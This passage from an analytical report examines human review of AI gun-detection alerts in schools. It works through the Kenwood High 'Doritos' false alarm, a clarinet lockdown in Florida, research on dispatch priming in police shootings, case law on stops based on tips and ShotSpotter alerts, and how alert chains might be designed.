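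It is hard to say how many errors a clip would prevent from these results, because Barton and colleagues used stills and the Loughborough team used clips, but their viewers and objects also differed. A better experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same alerts, one with stills only and the other with stills and clips, and measure how long each decision took.

Showing the detector's confidence score is riskier. The studies of three-level alarms mentioned earlier suggest that people can make good use of a rough indication of likelihood, but a confidence score can be far from the real probability. In the earlier example, a score of 90% corresponded to a real probability of 0.9% in a school corridor, and a reviewer prone to automation bias might well accept the 90%. Displaying how often past alerts with a similar score were correct would be safer. Huegli and colleagues told their screeners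 how often the software was wrong and gave them 66 practice images with feedback. A vendor could easily do the same for new reviewers.

Reviewers who see only alerts have an easier job than people who watch live video. In one of the control rooms that Darker and colleagues visited, three operators were responsible for 172 cameras, and the researchers cite evidence that people can watch attentively for only about an hour. Rarity also causes problems in continuous viewing. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed the rarer of two targets more often and took longer to find it.

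However, reviewers who see only alerts cannot catch a gun that the software missed, so a school still needs staff who report what they see for themselves. Reviewers also know little about what happened before an alert, though being able to rewind the recording and open nearby cameras would help.

### One reviewer or two?

A second reviewer helps only with mistakes that the first would not make every time. In some search experiments, most errors are random, and people often find on a second look what they missed on the first. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that when displays contained both an easier and a harder target, people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of displays, almost twice the 6.8% expected if their misses had been random.

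A gun that is 16 pixels wide and half hidden by a hand is probably hard for anyone to recognize, so two reviewers may both reject the alert. A second reviewer is likely to help more when the first was distracted or pressed the wrong button.

The two reviewers should also decide separately, because having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed to improve detection of rare targets. Medical screening often uses two readers, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared this with inserting test cases into one reader's work. Single readers with inserted test cases did not find more cancers than two readers did. A monitoring company should therefore not assume that test images can replace a second reviewer, although it can still use them to measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

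### Can a reviewer confirm a gun within seconds?

ZeroEyes' best-case verification time of 3 to 5 seconds is believable for a clear image, since the officers in Barton and colleagues' test needed no more than one second to reach 95% accuracy. But the figure does not measure how accurate ZeroEyes' analysts are at that speed, and none of the experiments above tested a vendor's reviewers.

A "confirmed" alert may not have been checked by a person. GunsWeek's promotional article *How does real-time firearm detection using existing security cameras actually work?* describes a system from Coram that sends suspected gun detections to the cloud for "secondary validation" and then delivers alerts "within seconds". That second check may well be done by software. A school should ask whether a person or software confirms the alerts.

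More time does not guarantee a better decision. Forcing people to answer more slowly was another remedy that did not help them find rare targets. Extra time is probably more useful if reviewers also get new evidence, such as the next part of the clip. In a different experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught some of their own misses, which suggests that they had answered too fast. An "undo" button could therefore let reviewers restore some alerts for real guns that they have just cancelled. It is less useful for a false alert that they have just confirmed, because the police may already be on their way.

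A district cannot learn its reviewers' miss rate from everyday use. By the 3/T rule, a reviewer would have to check 60 real gun alerts without missing one to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5%. At 0.8 correct alerts a year, that would take 75 years. A district could stage 60 gun alerts within a few months.

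## What happened when the review step failed?

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, the district's reviewers correctly cancelled a false gun alert within about two minutes, but armed police arrived 17 minutes later anyway. The principal had reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, and says she hadn't noticed the cancellation. At a middle school in Florida, reviewers wrongly confirmed a clarinet as a gun. The experiments above measure only how well people judge an image, so they don't cover failures like Kenwood's, which happened after the reviewers had judged the image correctly.

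### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him on a school camera as possibly holding a gun.

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except for the 7:21 dispatch time, which comes from the students' lawsuit as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

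| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert goes out |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police employee review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal contacts the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because the school day is over |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers (alleged) |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

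The police department's liaison for school safety helped cancel the alert, so at least one person in the department knew there was no gun about 11 minutes before the school resource officer heard from the principal.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished his snack and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police arrived. He said officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found only the bag. He told a local television station he had wondered whether he was about to die, according to Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution for School Security* (2025).

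Accounts differ on what happened to his friends. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that police detained all four teenagers and searched one of them. The students allege that officers made all four kneel, handcuffed them, and searched them and their belongings. Police body cameras recorded at least part of the encounter, so a court should be able to resolve the discrepancy.

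The same CBS article seems to place the cancellation after the search. That is almost certainly wrong, because the district, Omnilert and the students agree that the reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes.

### Two reviews with opposite results

Omnilert's own monitoring team reviewed and approved the image before the district's staff checked it. Blake Mitchell, a company spokesperson, told The Baltimore Banner that the team verified the image because it closely resembled a gun, then forwarded it to the district within seconds. The district's description of how the system works mentions only the review by its own staff.

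The second review helped because the district's reviewers caught the vendor's mistake. But the students allege that the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's team approved an alert. If so, the 15 people on the list already had a picture of a supposed gunman when the more careful review began. That review could still prevent an official request for police.

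Approval by the first team, Omnilert's, may also have meant little. Fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts needed a call to the police, so if the team checked them all, it passed many harmless images. That would fit the company's statement that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people for review. A principal who received an alert marked as verified could easily have thought it meant more than a possible firearm.

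People also disagree about how misleading the picture was. Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still see a gun. Allen said the picture police showed him looked like a bag of chips. The students allege that the district's three reviewers also recognised it as a bag of chips. This counts against Mitchell's claim, although the reviewers may have relied on the short video that came with the picture. Omnilert has not released the picture, citing its privacy policy. An independent tester could settle the question by showing it, with the faces blurred, to people who don't know the case.

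Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and gave a slightly different explanation. The Banner reports that the inspector general found the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag itself. Allen was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, possibly as he put the bag away. His description, quoted by Campus Security Today, was "two hands and one finger out", which fits less well.

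The software may not distinguish much between the hand and the bag, because a network trained on pictures of people holding guns can learn the shape of the hand together with that of the gun.

According to the lawsuit, the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. No court has tested that claim. If recipients saw the number, they may have taken it to mean a 90% chance that Allen had a gun, although the real probability can be far lower where guns are rare.

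### Did the principal override the cancellation or miss it?

Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, told WMAR-2 News that the principal, Kate Smith, had photos and video of the incident and still overrode the cancellation. The district's spokesperson initially said that Smith did not know about the cancellation and had followed protocol by telling the school resource officer. The spokesperson later clarified that administrators are expected to deal directly with the central security office.

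The inspector general's account supports the view that Smith missed the cancellation, but it relies on what she told investigators. According to The Banner, she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. She said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who told her they had already cleared the school grounds. Investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone screen to see a student's hand could make someone overlook the cancellation text.

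That is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. If Smith opened the alert immediately, the cancellation could have arrived while she was studying the image, but she then had another 11 minutes to notice it before she contacted the officer. The students allege that she opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation. In that case, the cancellation should already have been on her phone. Someone alarmed by a picture of a possible gun might still go straight to it and ignore the other messages.

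"Override" also misdescribes what happened in the software. Smith did not reactivate the alert in Omnilert's system, where Baltimore County Public Schools records no further action after the reviewers cancelled it. She contacted the officer outside the system, whether or not she knew about the cancellation. The complaint, as International Business Times UK describes it, alleges that she did not acknowledge the cancellation notice, which is different from reading it and deciding to ignore it.

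Smith may have been unsure what she was looking at. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says she told the officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. The complaint also quotes a text from her thanking the officer for checking, after he had told her it was only a bag of chips. Both messages suggest that she wanted someone to check an uncertain picture, but neither shows whether she had seen the cancellation. Records of when she opened each message would be much better evidence of that.

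If Smith did miss the cancellation, her decision is easy to understand. Omnilert's reviewers had approved the picture as showing a gun, and if they were right, people could have died while she waited. The district had sent her the alert "for awareness" and expected her to leave the decision to others, which is a lot to ask of a principal who thinks she sees an armed person outside her school.

### The inspector general's findings

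The investigation began after the inspector general's office received several complaints. Some complainants called the system ineffective, while others claimed that it flagged disadvantaged students and students of colour more than other students. The report came out in November 2025.

Staff told investigators that principals, assistant principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general could not verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. The Banner reported that there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. UA.News reported that Smith had not been trained, but this account is third-hand and may be unreliable.

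Better training might have led Smith to keep trying the central security office before she contacted the officer. It would have done less to help her notice a text message she had overlooked.

The report also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers had finished their work before the precinct received the call. The official timeline doesn't show anyone asking them about the alert before officers set out.

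The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it doesn't use race or gender and analyzes only moving objects. This argument is weak because a detector that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes with some groups. Neither The Banner's nor WMAR-2 News's account of the report mentions a comparison of false alarm rates by race. The finding therefore shows only that investigators found no evidence of bias.

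Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Davis asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. An investigator couldn't answer that by examining the software, because the question concerns a person's decision, or by examining this incident alone. They would need to know how administrators responded to similar alerts about white students.

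The inspector general made three recommendations, as The Banner reports:

- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- Executive staff and county police should have training on the alert procedures twice a year.

The district said it would adopt them. By then it had retrained all administrators and its police partners, and reminded school resource officers of the procedures for evenings and weekends. People learn which route to use from the retraining, and a shorter list of recipients would reduce the number who could use the wrong one.

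Charles County, another Maryland district that installed Omnilert in 2023, sends the system's alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told The Baltimore Banner that principals are not security experts and that his district had not had any false positives. He may have meant none that reached the police, since he described sending principals pictures of flagged students and contacting the parents of those who were playing with toy weapons. Baltimore County's spokesperson replied that her district serves far more students.

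### Claims that a court has yet to test

The four students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. They are suing Omnilert, the county, the school board, Smith, the head of school safety and police officers. Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

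The students claim that the responding officers had the picture of Allen with the chips but did not look at it before they drew their guns. If true, this was another missed chance to stop the response. International Business Times UK reports that Smith allegedly sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to police. Even if that is true, the picture may not have gone beyond the precinct. Messages and dispatch records should show which officers received it and when.

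Engel also asks why none of the ten police employees who received the original alert told the responding officers that it was harmless. The employees may not have known that officers were on the way. The cancellation had closed the matter for them, and the new call came in by phone as a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The precinct had no reason to ask them unless it connected that call with the cancelled alert.

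According to The Banner, the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts needed a call to the police. Some coverage of the lawsuit, such as The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, overstates this by reporting that the office found 99% of the alerts to be false positives. The alerts that didn't need a call weren't all necessarily false, though most probably were.

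Omnilert's position has changed since the incident. In October 2025 the company said its system had "operated as designed" and its involvement ended once the event was marked as resolved, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program had done what it was supposed to do by sending an alert for people to check. After the lawsuit, Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that what the students went through should not have happened, apologised for their fear and said a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

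In its later statement, Omnilert credits the district's staff with cancelling the alert but doesn't mention that its own reviewers had approved it. The two statements are otherwise compatible. The detector and the district's reviewers may have done what the design required, but the design still allowed another person to send the police. The district and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit.

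The students' families and lawyers say the effects have been lasting. In November 2025 Davis said Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him. A year later Engel said his clients had flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety. The students also allege that other pupils spread rumours that they had been carrying weapons. A cancellation notice could not correct those rumours, because it went only to the people who had received the alert.

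### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, an alert about a student's clarinet put Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, into a "Code Red" lockdown. The school used ZeroEyes, whose reviewers had seen the image and passed it on. OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025), a machine-written summary, instead describes the lockdown as an automatic response to a software error.

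ZeroEyes defended the decision, saying that the student had held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle and that schools want to hear about an image if there is any doubt. On this account, the reviewers may have been wrong about the object but right to follow their instructions. The cost rule described earlier supports such instructions.

That defence is reasonable, but a company that sends an alert for every doubtful image can't also promise "zero false positives", as one version of ZeroEyes' website does. Schools and police also need to know how sure the reviewers are, because if they treat every confirmed alert as a definite gun, a doubtful image can cause a lockdown.

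A clarinet is a long, dark tube, so a second reviewer looking at the same still might well have made the same mistake. But someone at the school might have recognised the student or known about a band rehearsal. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers corrected the vendor's reviewers within two minutes. Because ZeroEyes usually contacts 911 and the school at the same time, the school has little chance to correct a mistake before police receive the alert.

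### The alert at Parkville

In November 2025, a few weeks after the Kenwood incident, police went to Parkville High, another Baltimore County school, because an AI security system had flagged a possible gun. The school moved students to another location, and officers found no threat, according to a Patch report listed in the AI Incident Database.

It is unclear whether a reviewer confirmed the Parkville alert or someone called the police some other way. "No threat" could also mean the object was anything from an umbrella to a toy gun. If a reviewer was unsure and asked officers to check, the review may have worked as the district intended, even though the alert was false.

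### Where each review broke down

| Case | Wrong confirmation | Correct cancellation not received | Second route to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | Yes, by Omnilert's team | Yes, by the principal's account | Yes, through the school resource officer |
| Lawton Chiles | Yes, by ZeroEyes' team | No, nobody cancelled the alert in time | None reported |
| Parkville | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

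All three failures contributed to what happened at Kenwood. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something goes really badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". If Omnilert's team had rejected the image, Smith would presumably not have seen it. If she had read and accepted the cancellation, she would have had no reason to contact the officer. And if the precinct had checked with the district's security office first, it would have learned that the alert was false.

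If a court accepts that Smith saw the cancellation and ignored it, the entry in the third column changes to "no". The second route is still a failure either way, because it let one person, by mistake or on purpose, send police to a cancelled alert without the agreement of the people responsible for checking it.

The table does not cover the opposite failure, in which a reviewer wrongly cancels an alert about a real gun. That did not happen in any of these cases or in the Antioch shooting, where there was no alert to cancel.

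### How often does this happen?

A few publicised cases can prove that each kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. A lockdown becomes news because hundreds of families hear about it. Usually only a few staff know about a correct cancellation, and a wrongly cancelled alert about a real gun may never come to light if nobody fires the gun. News stories will therefore overstate how common wrong confirmations are relative to wrong cancellations. Reporters were probably also more interested in the Parkville alert because it came so soon after Kenwood.

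Even a very careful group of recipients could eventually produce an incident like Kenwood, and a longer list of recipients makes one more likely. Suppose the three people who cancelled the alert were among its 15 recipients, which leaves 12 others. The students' lawyer's figure implies roughly 8,800 false alerts in two years. If 12 people received each one, they would have about 106,000 chances to call the police by mistake, and a single mistake would be enough to produce such an incident. This estimate is rough, because the lawyer's figure is unconfirmed and the recipients may vary from school to school.

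One incident in 8,800 alerts is also too little data for a reliable rate. If Kenwood was the only such incident, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 1,600 alerts to one in 350,000. Even that interval is valid only if Baltimore County was chosen for study before the incident, and the district drew attention because of it. About 50 districts use Omnilert, so looking only at the one where something went wrong makes the failure seem more frequent than it is across all of them.

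Entries in the AI Incident Database don't give a reliable count of failures, because the database depends on people reporting incidents and groups later events with similar causes under the first one. Successes are just as hard to count. Jones said in a public statement that the district and the police had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the statement gives no details or numbers.

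Baltimore County could measure its own rate by matching every cancelled alert with police calls to the same school during the next hour. That would find other cases in which officers went to a school over a cancelled alert, including any where no gun was drawn and there was no news coverage.

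## How does an alert affect what police officers do?

A false report of a gun can make officers more likely to shoot an unarmed person. In the main simulator experiment, 62% of officers who had heard that a man appeared to be holding a gun shot him when he pulled out a phone, compared with 28% of those who had heard nothing about a weapon. Officers on their way to an alert often know only what a dispatcher has told them, so the dispatcher's wording matters a great deal.

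### What the officer doesn't hear

Suppose a detector flags a possible gun for review. The reviewer tells the 911 center that a student by the gym seems to have a gun, though the picture is dark. The dispatcher enters a call for a person with a weapon, and that is all the officers hear. Although nobody has lied, the officers don't know that the picture was dark or that the reviewer was unsure.

| What the reviewer has | What the officer may get | Possible result |
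|---|---|---|
| A picture and a video clip | A spoken description | The officer can't judge the object before arriving |
| Doubt about the object | "Person with a weapon" | The officer expects a gun |
| Knowledge that software raised the alert | A report from the school | The officer assumes that a witness saw a gun |
| A later cancellation | Nothing | The officer responds to an alert that reviewers have rejected |

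Dispatchers have good reason to mention a weapon even when they are unsure there is one, because officers could die if they arrive unprepared. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) explain in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* that dispatchers routinely ask about weapons and that a gun raises a call's priority. Some callers falsely report a gun to get a faster response.

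In November 2014 a police officer in Cleveland, Ohio, shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice within seconds of arriving at a park. The dispatcher had described a Black male on the swings who was pointing a gun at people. Rice had an airsoft pistol. The 911 caller had said the gun was probably fake and the person holding it was probably a juvenile, but neither remark reached the officers.

Sending the picture to officers helps only if they look at it, and the Kenwood students claim that the officers in their case did not. An officer driving fast to an emergency has little chance to study a photo on a phone.

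Passing a message through several people can also make one observation look like several. If a monitoring company, a principal and a school police officer all report a gun, a dispatcher may think three people saw it, when all three looked at the same still image.

### Taylor's experiment

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how a dispatcher's message affects decisions to shoot. He recruited 306 officers from 18 agencies, according to Inlander's *Study: Cops with erroneous dispatch information more likely to shoot in error*. Most were men on patrol duty, with an average of 11 years in the job. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure.

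Each officer stood alone in front of a blank simulator screen with a laser training pistol. A recorded dispatcher reported a possible trespass by a white man who was walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. The others heard one of two updates on the way, chosen at random. Half heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and half heard that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

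The screen then showed a man who matched the description, with a hand in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled the hand out quickly and pointed something at the officer. For about half of the officers it was a phone, held as if to film them, and for the rest it was a handgun.

| Update on the way | Shot the man with the phone | Shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 100% |
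| "Appears to be holding a gun" | 62% | 100% |
| "Appears to be talking on a cell phone" | 6% | 100% |

Only about 50 officers in each group saw the phone, so the percentages are imprecise. The gap of 34 percentage points between the officers who expected a gun and those who had no update could be anywhere from about 16 to 52 points, which is still a large effect for one short sentence.

Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he rejects the alternative explanation that officers put their own safety first whenever they are unsure. The figures support him. Mistaken shootings fell from 28% to 6% when the dispatcher mentioned a phone, and officers who cared only about their own safety would have had little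 reason to hold fire because of that message.

All the officers shot the man when he had a gun, whether or not they had been correctly warned about it. The warning may have made them shoot sooner. Taylor observed informally that officers who expected a phone fired much later when the man drew a gun. Wrongly reassuring officers could therefore put them in danger.

In the earlier example with one reviewer, about one police call in 290 involved a real gun, so a dispatcher who announced a gun on every call would be wrong on the other 289.

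### Other tests, and what nobody has tested

Later evidence is mixed. In *Virtual reality for law enforcement training* (2022), Potts, Hawken and colleagues gave 77 volunteers at a policing conference a headset, a holster and a controller shaped like a gun. The volunteers responded to a call about an unknown man acting strangely, who held either a gun or a phone. Some volunteers heard a priming message, but it had no significant effect.

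This is weak evidence against Taylor's result. Only about half of the volunteers worked in law enforcement, and an even split would put about 19 people in each of the four conditions. A comparison of two groups that small would miss an effect as large as Taylor's nearly half the time. In an earlier firearms simulator experiment, Mitchell and Flin (2007) also found that a threatening briefing did not significantly change officers' decisions to shoot, so the effect may depend on the wording and the scenario.

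Forepaugh's thesis, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (2020), provides some support for Taylor. In its simulations, the threat in the dispatch message mattered more to the decision than the suspect's race did. Forepaugh calls the analysis preliminary.

None of these experiments tested what happens when a dispatcher corrects a mistake. Taylor's officers heard about either a phone or a gun, but none heard about a gun and then learned that it was a phone. Taylor argues that people tend to cling to their first interpretation even after receiving better information. If he is right, a cancellation that reaches officers on the road will only partly undo the original message's effect. Barton and colleagues recommend that officers practise for calls in which the dispatcher's information turns out to be wrong.

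There also seems to be no published experiment in which officers knew that a warning came from an algorithm. Officers might discount such a warning because they have seen many false alarms, or trust it because they assume the software is accurate. The closest real cases involve ShotSpotter, a system of microphones meant to detect gunfire. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) cites a report that police responding to a ShotSpotter alert shot at a child who was lighting fireworks. One case can't show whether the alert made the officers more likely to fire, but shooting at the child is the kind of mistake one would expect from Taylor's results.

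### From the simulator to a real call

Taylor's percentages don't predict how often police will shoot someone after a false alert, because every man in his videos made a sudden movement that looked like an attack. Most people whom police stop don't thrust a phone at them. Officers and trainees in the experiment mentioned earlier could not see the object that actors drew, but the speed and manner of the movement influenced whether they thought it was a weapon.

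Officers in the simulator also lacked most of the options they would have on a real call, where they can park further away, take cover, talk to the person or wait for a colleague. On the other hand, officers on a real call are frightened and may have poor light. The comparison between Taylor's groups is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, because all the officers who saw the phone faced the same video.

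The type of test can reverse the result. In simpler tests, where people look at photographs and press a button to "shoot", untrained civilians under time pressure tend to shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. In *Reverse Racism Effect*, James, James and Vila (2016) put 80 patrol officers in realistic simulators, and the officers were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. A commentator with experience of policing and dispatch made the related criticism, in the Journal of Emergency Dispatch, that officers don't usually shoot people merely for having a gun and that a still photograph shows no threatening behaviour.

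Johnson and colleagues estimate from a database kept by The Guardian that in 55% of police shootings, dispatchers had told officers whether the person was armed. This doesn't show that the information caused any of the shootings, since people reported as armed often are armed.

Johnson and colleagues also describe a model that helps explain why extra time might prevent mistakes. In this model, an officer starts with some leaning towards shooting or not shooting, then gathers evidence until there is enough to decide. A report of a gun could change the initial leaning, or it could make the same gesture look more threatening. If only the initial leaning changes, an officer who waits for more evidence should largely overcome a false report. If the report also changes how the officer interprets each movement, waiting will help less, unless the officer gets a clear view of the object.

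### When may police stop someone because of a tip?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Under Terry v. Ohio (1968), an officer may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts that suggest a crime, not just a hunch. The officer can be well under 50% sure. To pat the person down for weapons, the officer must also reasonably suspect that the person is armed and dangerous. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard.

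A visible gun is not always evidence of a crime. In Northrup v. City of Toledo (2015), a federal appeals court held that police could not detain a man just for openly carrying a pistol where state law allowed it. Guns are illegal in most American schools, so an alert from a school corridor is stronger evidence of a crime than the same alert from a street.

The leading case on tips about guns is Florida v. J.L. (2000). An anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a certain bus stop with a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt there. They saw no gun and no threatening movement, but they searched him and took a pistol from his pocket.

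The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the search was illegal, even though the tip was true. The caller had described the boy accurately, but anyone at the bus stop could have done that. A tip must be "reliable in its assertion of illegality", and the police did not know how the caller had learned about a hidden gun. The Court also refused to create an exception for guns, partly because anyone could then get an enemy searched with one phone call.

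The Court did not decide whether a report of a bomb would need to be as reliable, or whether officials could search people on weaker evidence in places such as schools and airports, where people have less privacy.

### A gunshot alert in Peoria

United States v. Rickmon is the federal appeals decision that comes closest to addressing an AI weapon alert. It involved ShotSpotter, whose software locates possible gunshots. A person listens to the recording before the company alerts the police. At 4:40 one morning in July 2018, ShotSpotter reported two gunshots on a dead-end street in Peoria, Illinois, and then three more. The dispatcher also passed on reports of cars leaving and a man running away.

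About five minutes later, an officer stopped the only car he saw on the street. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had a bullet wound in his leg, and the officer found a handgun under his seat. Rickmon, whose criminal record barred him from having a gun, received a 75-month sentence.

In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a Seventh Circuit panel voted two to one to uphold a car stop that followed a ShotSpotter alert. The majority compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and doubted that a single alert would amount to reasonable suspicion. They upheld the stop because of the additional circumstances, which were the 911 reports, the seriousness of a shooting, how close the stop was to the shots in time and place, the empty road and earlier gunfire in the area. Chief Judge Diane Wood dissented, arguing that nothing connected that car to the shots. The officer had admitted that he would have stopped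 any car on the street.

The police had no record of how often ShotSpotter's alerts in Peoria were wrong, and the majority of the judges left the question of the system's reliability for a future case. The judges treated the alert as an anonymous tip even though a person had checked the recording. If a school relies on human review, a court might not treat its confirmed alerts as eyewitness reports.

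Some judges would accept weaker evidence when the suspected crime is more serious. Three justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court took this view in another ShotSpotter case in 2022, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). Their reasoning resembles the threshold rule described earlier, in which a more harmful miss justifies acting on a lower probability. But the threshold also depends on the harm of a false alarm, which is high when officers arrive with guns drawn. The law review article *Bang!* criticises police for using ShotSpotter to create reasonable suspicion where none exists.

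Judges may also have to decide whose knowledge counts when police justify a stop. In Rickmon, the government wanted to rely on another 911 call, but the Seventh Circuit refused to consider it because the dispatcher had not told the officers about it. By the same logic, a reviewer's confirmation of an alert may not help justify a stop if the officers never heard about it.

It is harder to assess whether a stop is legal when the alert was cancelled but the officers were never told. Under United States v. Hensley (1985), officers may stop someone based on another department's bulletin only if the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion. If it did not, the stop is illegal, though the officers may have a good-faith defence if sued. A court could apply this rule to a dispatch based on a cancelled alert, but it might treat the person who renewed the report as a new source.

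No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether an AI weapon alert alone justifies a stop, but trial courts resolve many such disputes without publishing an opinion. The Kenwood lawsuit could lead to such a ruling because the students claim that police seized and searched them unreasonably.

### Is a reviewed image better evidence than a tip?

In some ways, an alert with a picture is clearly more reliable than an anonymous tip. In J.L., the police couldn't tell how the caller knew about the gun, whereas a picture shows what the reviewer relied on. It also shows which person to look for and when the camera saw them. Timing mattered in Navarette v. California (2014), where the Supreme Court accepted an anonymous 911 call about a dangerous driver partly because the caller seemed to be describing something that had just happened. Some anonymous callers also report people out of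 a grudge, which software doesn't do.

However, a picture is useful evidence only if it clearly shows a gun. In the one-reviewer example, 0.3% of confirmed alerts were correct. Courts have never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but 0.3% on its own is surely too low. An officer who looks at the picture acts as another reviewer. Based on the earlier figures for two reviewers, the probability that an alert is correct when both confirm it would rise to about 25% if their errors were independent, but only to 0.65% if both misjudged the same images. A sharp picture of a rifle would be much stronger evidence than either average suggests.

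Courts don't always require records from daily use. In Florida v. Harris (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a drug-sniffing dog's success in training or certification can be enough reason to trust its alert, and that a defendant may challenge the tests. A vendor could cite this ruling, but it gives weaker support to gun detectors, because a test set in which half of the images show guns is a poor guide to precision in a school. Police also usually use a dog where they already have some reason to look for drugs, while a detector examines everyone who passes.

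The legal case for a stop would therefore be strongest when a clear image is combined with new evidence, such as a teacher who has seen the gun or an officer who sees it on arrival. Even then, reasonable suspicion does not by itself justify pointing a gun at someone. Under Graham v. Connor (1989), courts judge force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, given what that officer had been told or had seen. A false message can therefore make a shooting both more likely and easier to defend in court.

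### A bag can wait

When an alert concerns a bag, officers can usually examine it before they confront anyone. They can keep people away, look at the recording and call a dog team. Under United States v. Place (1983), a dog's sniff of luggage in a public place is not a search, so police don't need to suspect a particular person before having a dog sniff the bag.

Losing information between the alert and the officers also does less harm when the alert is about a bag rather than a suspected gun. If the dispatcher says "bomb" instead of "unattended suitcase", officers may close a station unnecessarily, but each check of the suitcase gives them more evidence. With a suspected gun, officers often have to approach the person to get better evidence, and they may mistake a sudden movement for an attack and shoot. Waiting may not be safe either, since a person with a real gun could start firing.

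The difference largely disappears if police treat the bag's owner as a suspected bomber. Software that follows the owner through a station could lead armed officers to a person before anyone has checked the bag. In July 2005, police in London shot Jean Charles de Menezes dead on an Underground train after mistaking him for one of the men behind a failed bombing the day before. The surveillance team had not identified him with certainty, but the officers who shot him believed it had.

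## How should the chain from alert to police be designed and tested?

Only trained reviewers should see a new alert, and a cancellation should replace the alert on every device that received it. Officers should hear what the reviewers saw and how sure the reviewers were. No published trial seems to have compared such designs, so the evidence for them comes from the failures and experiments above. An operator should therefore test its own chain before relying on it. French and European rules require human oversight of some detectors, but neither sets a maximum error rate.

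The calculations below use the earlier example of 7,000 cameras, with 22,000 false alerts and 0.8 correct ones a year. As before, a police response to a false alert costs $5,000 and a correct alert prevents $10 million of harm.

### Who may confirm an alert?

During the Olympic trial, the Paris metro operator RATP kept most alerts away from the people who could send a team. Reviewers in a separate room checked each alert first. If they thought the event was real or possible, they called the security control room and named the event and the camera, and the control room decided whether to send anyone. According to the Comité d'évaluation, RATP chose this arrangement because sending alerts straight to the control room would have required extra screens there, which were difficult to install during the trial. The same arrangement at Kenwood High School would have kept the alert from the principal,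 because the district's reviewers rejected it.

The main objection to withholding alerts until they are reviewed is that it delays the warning to people near a real gun. A principal who receives the picture at once can lock the doors during the review. But about 27,600 of these warnings would be false for each correct one, and the principal would soon stop reading them. A reviewer who decides within 30 seconds can warn the school and the police with one button.

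If only one person has the authority to confirm an alert, nobody can confirm it when that person is ill or on another call. The authority should belong to a post that somebody always fills, with a named deputy. It also has to be clear whether a vendor's approval counts, since Omnilert's team and the district's reviewers disagreed about the Kenwood image.

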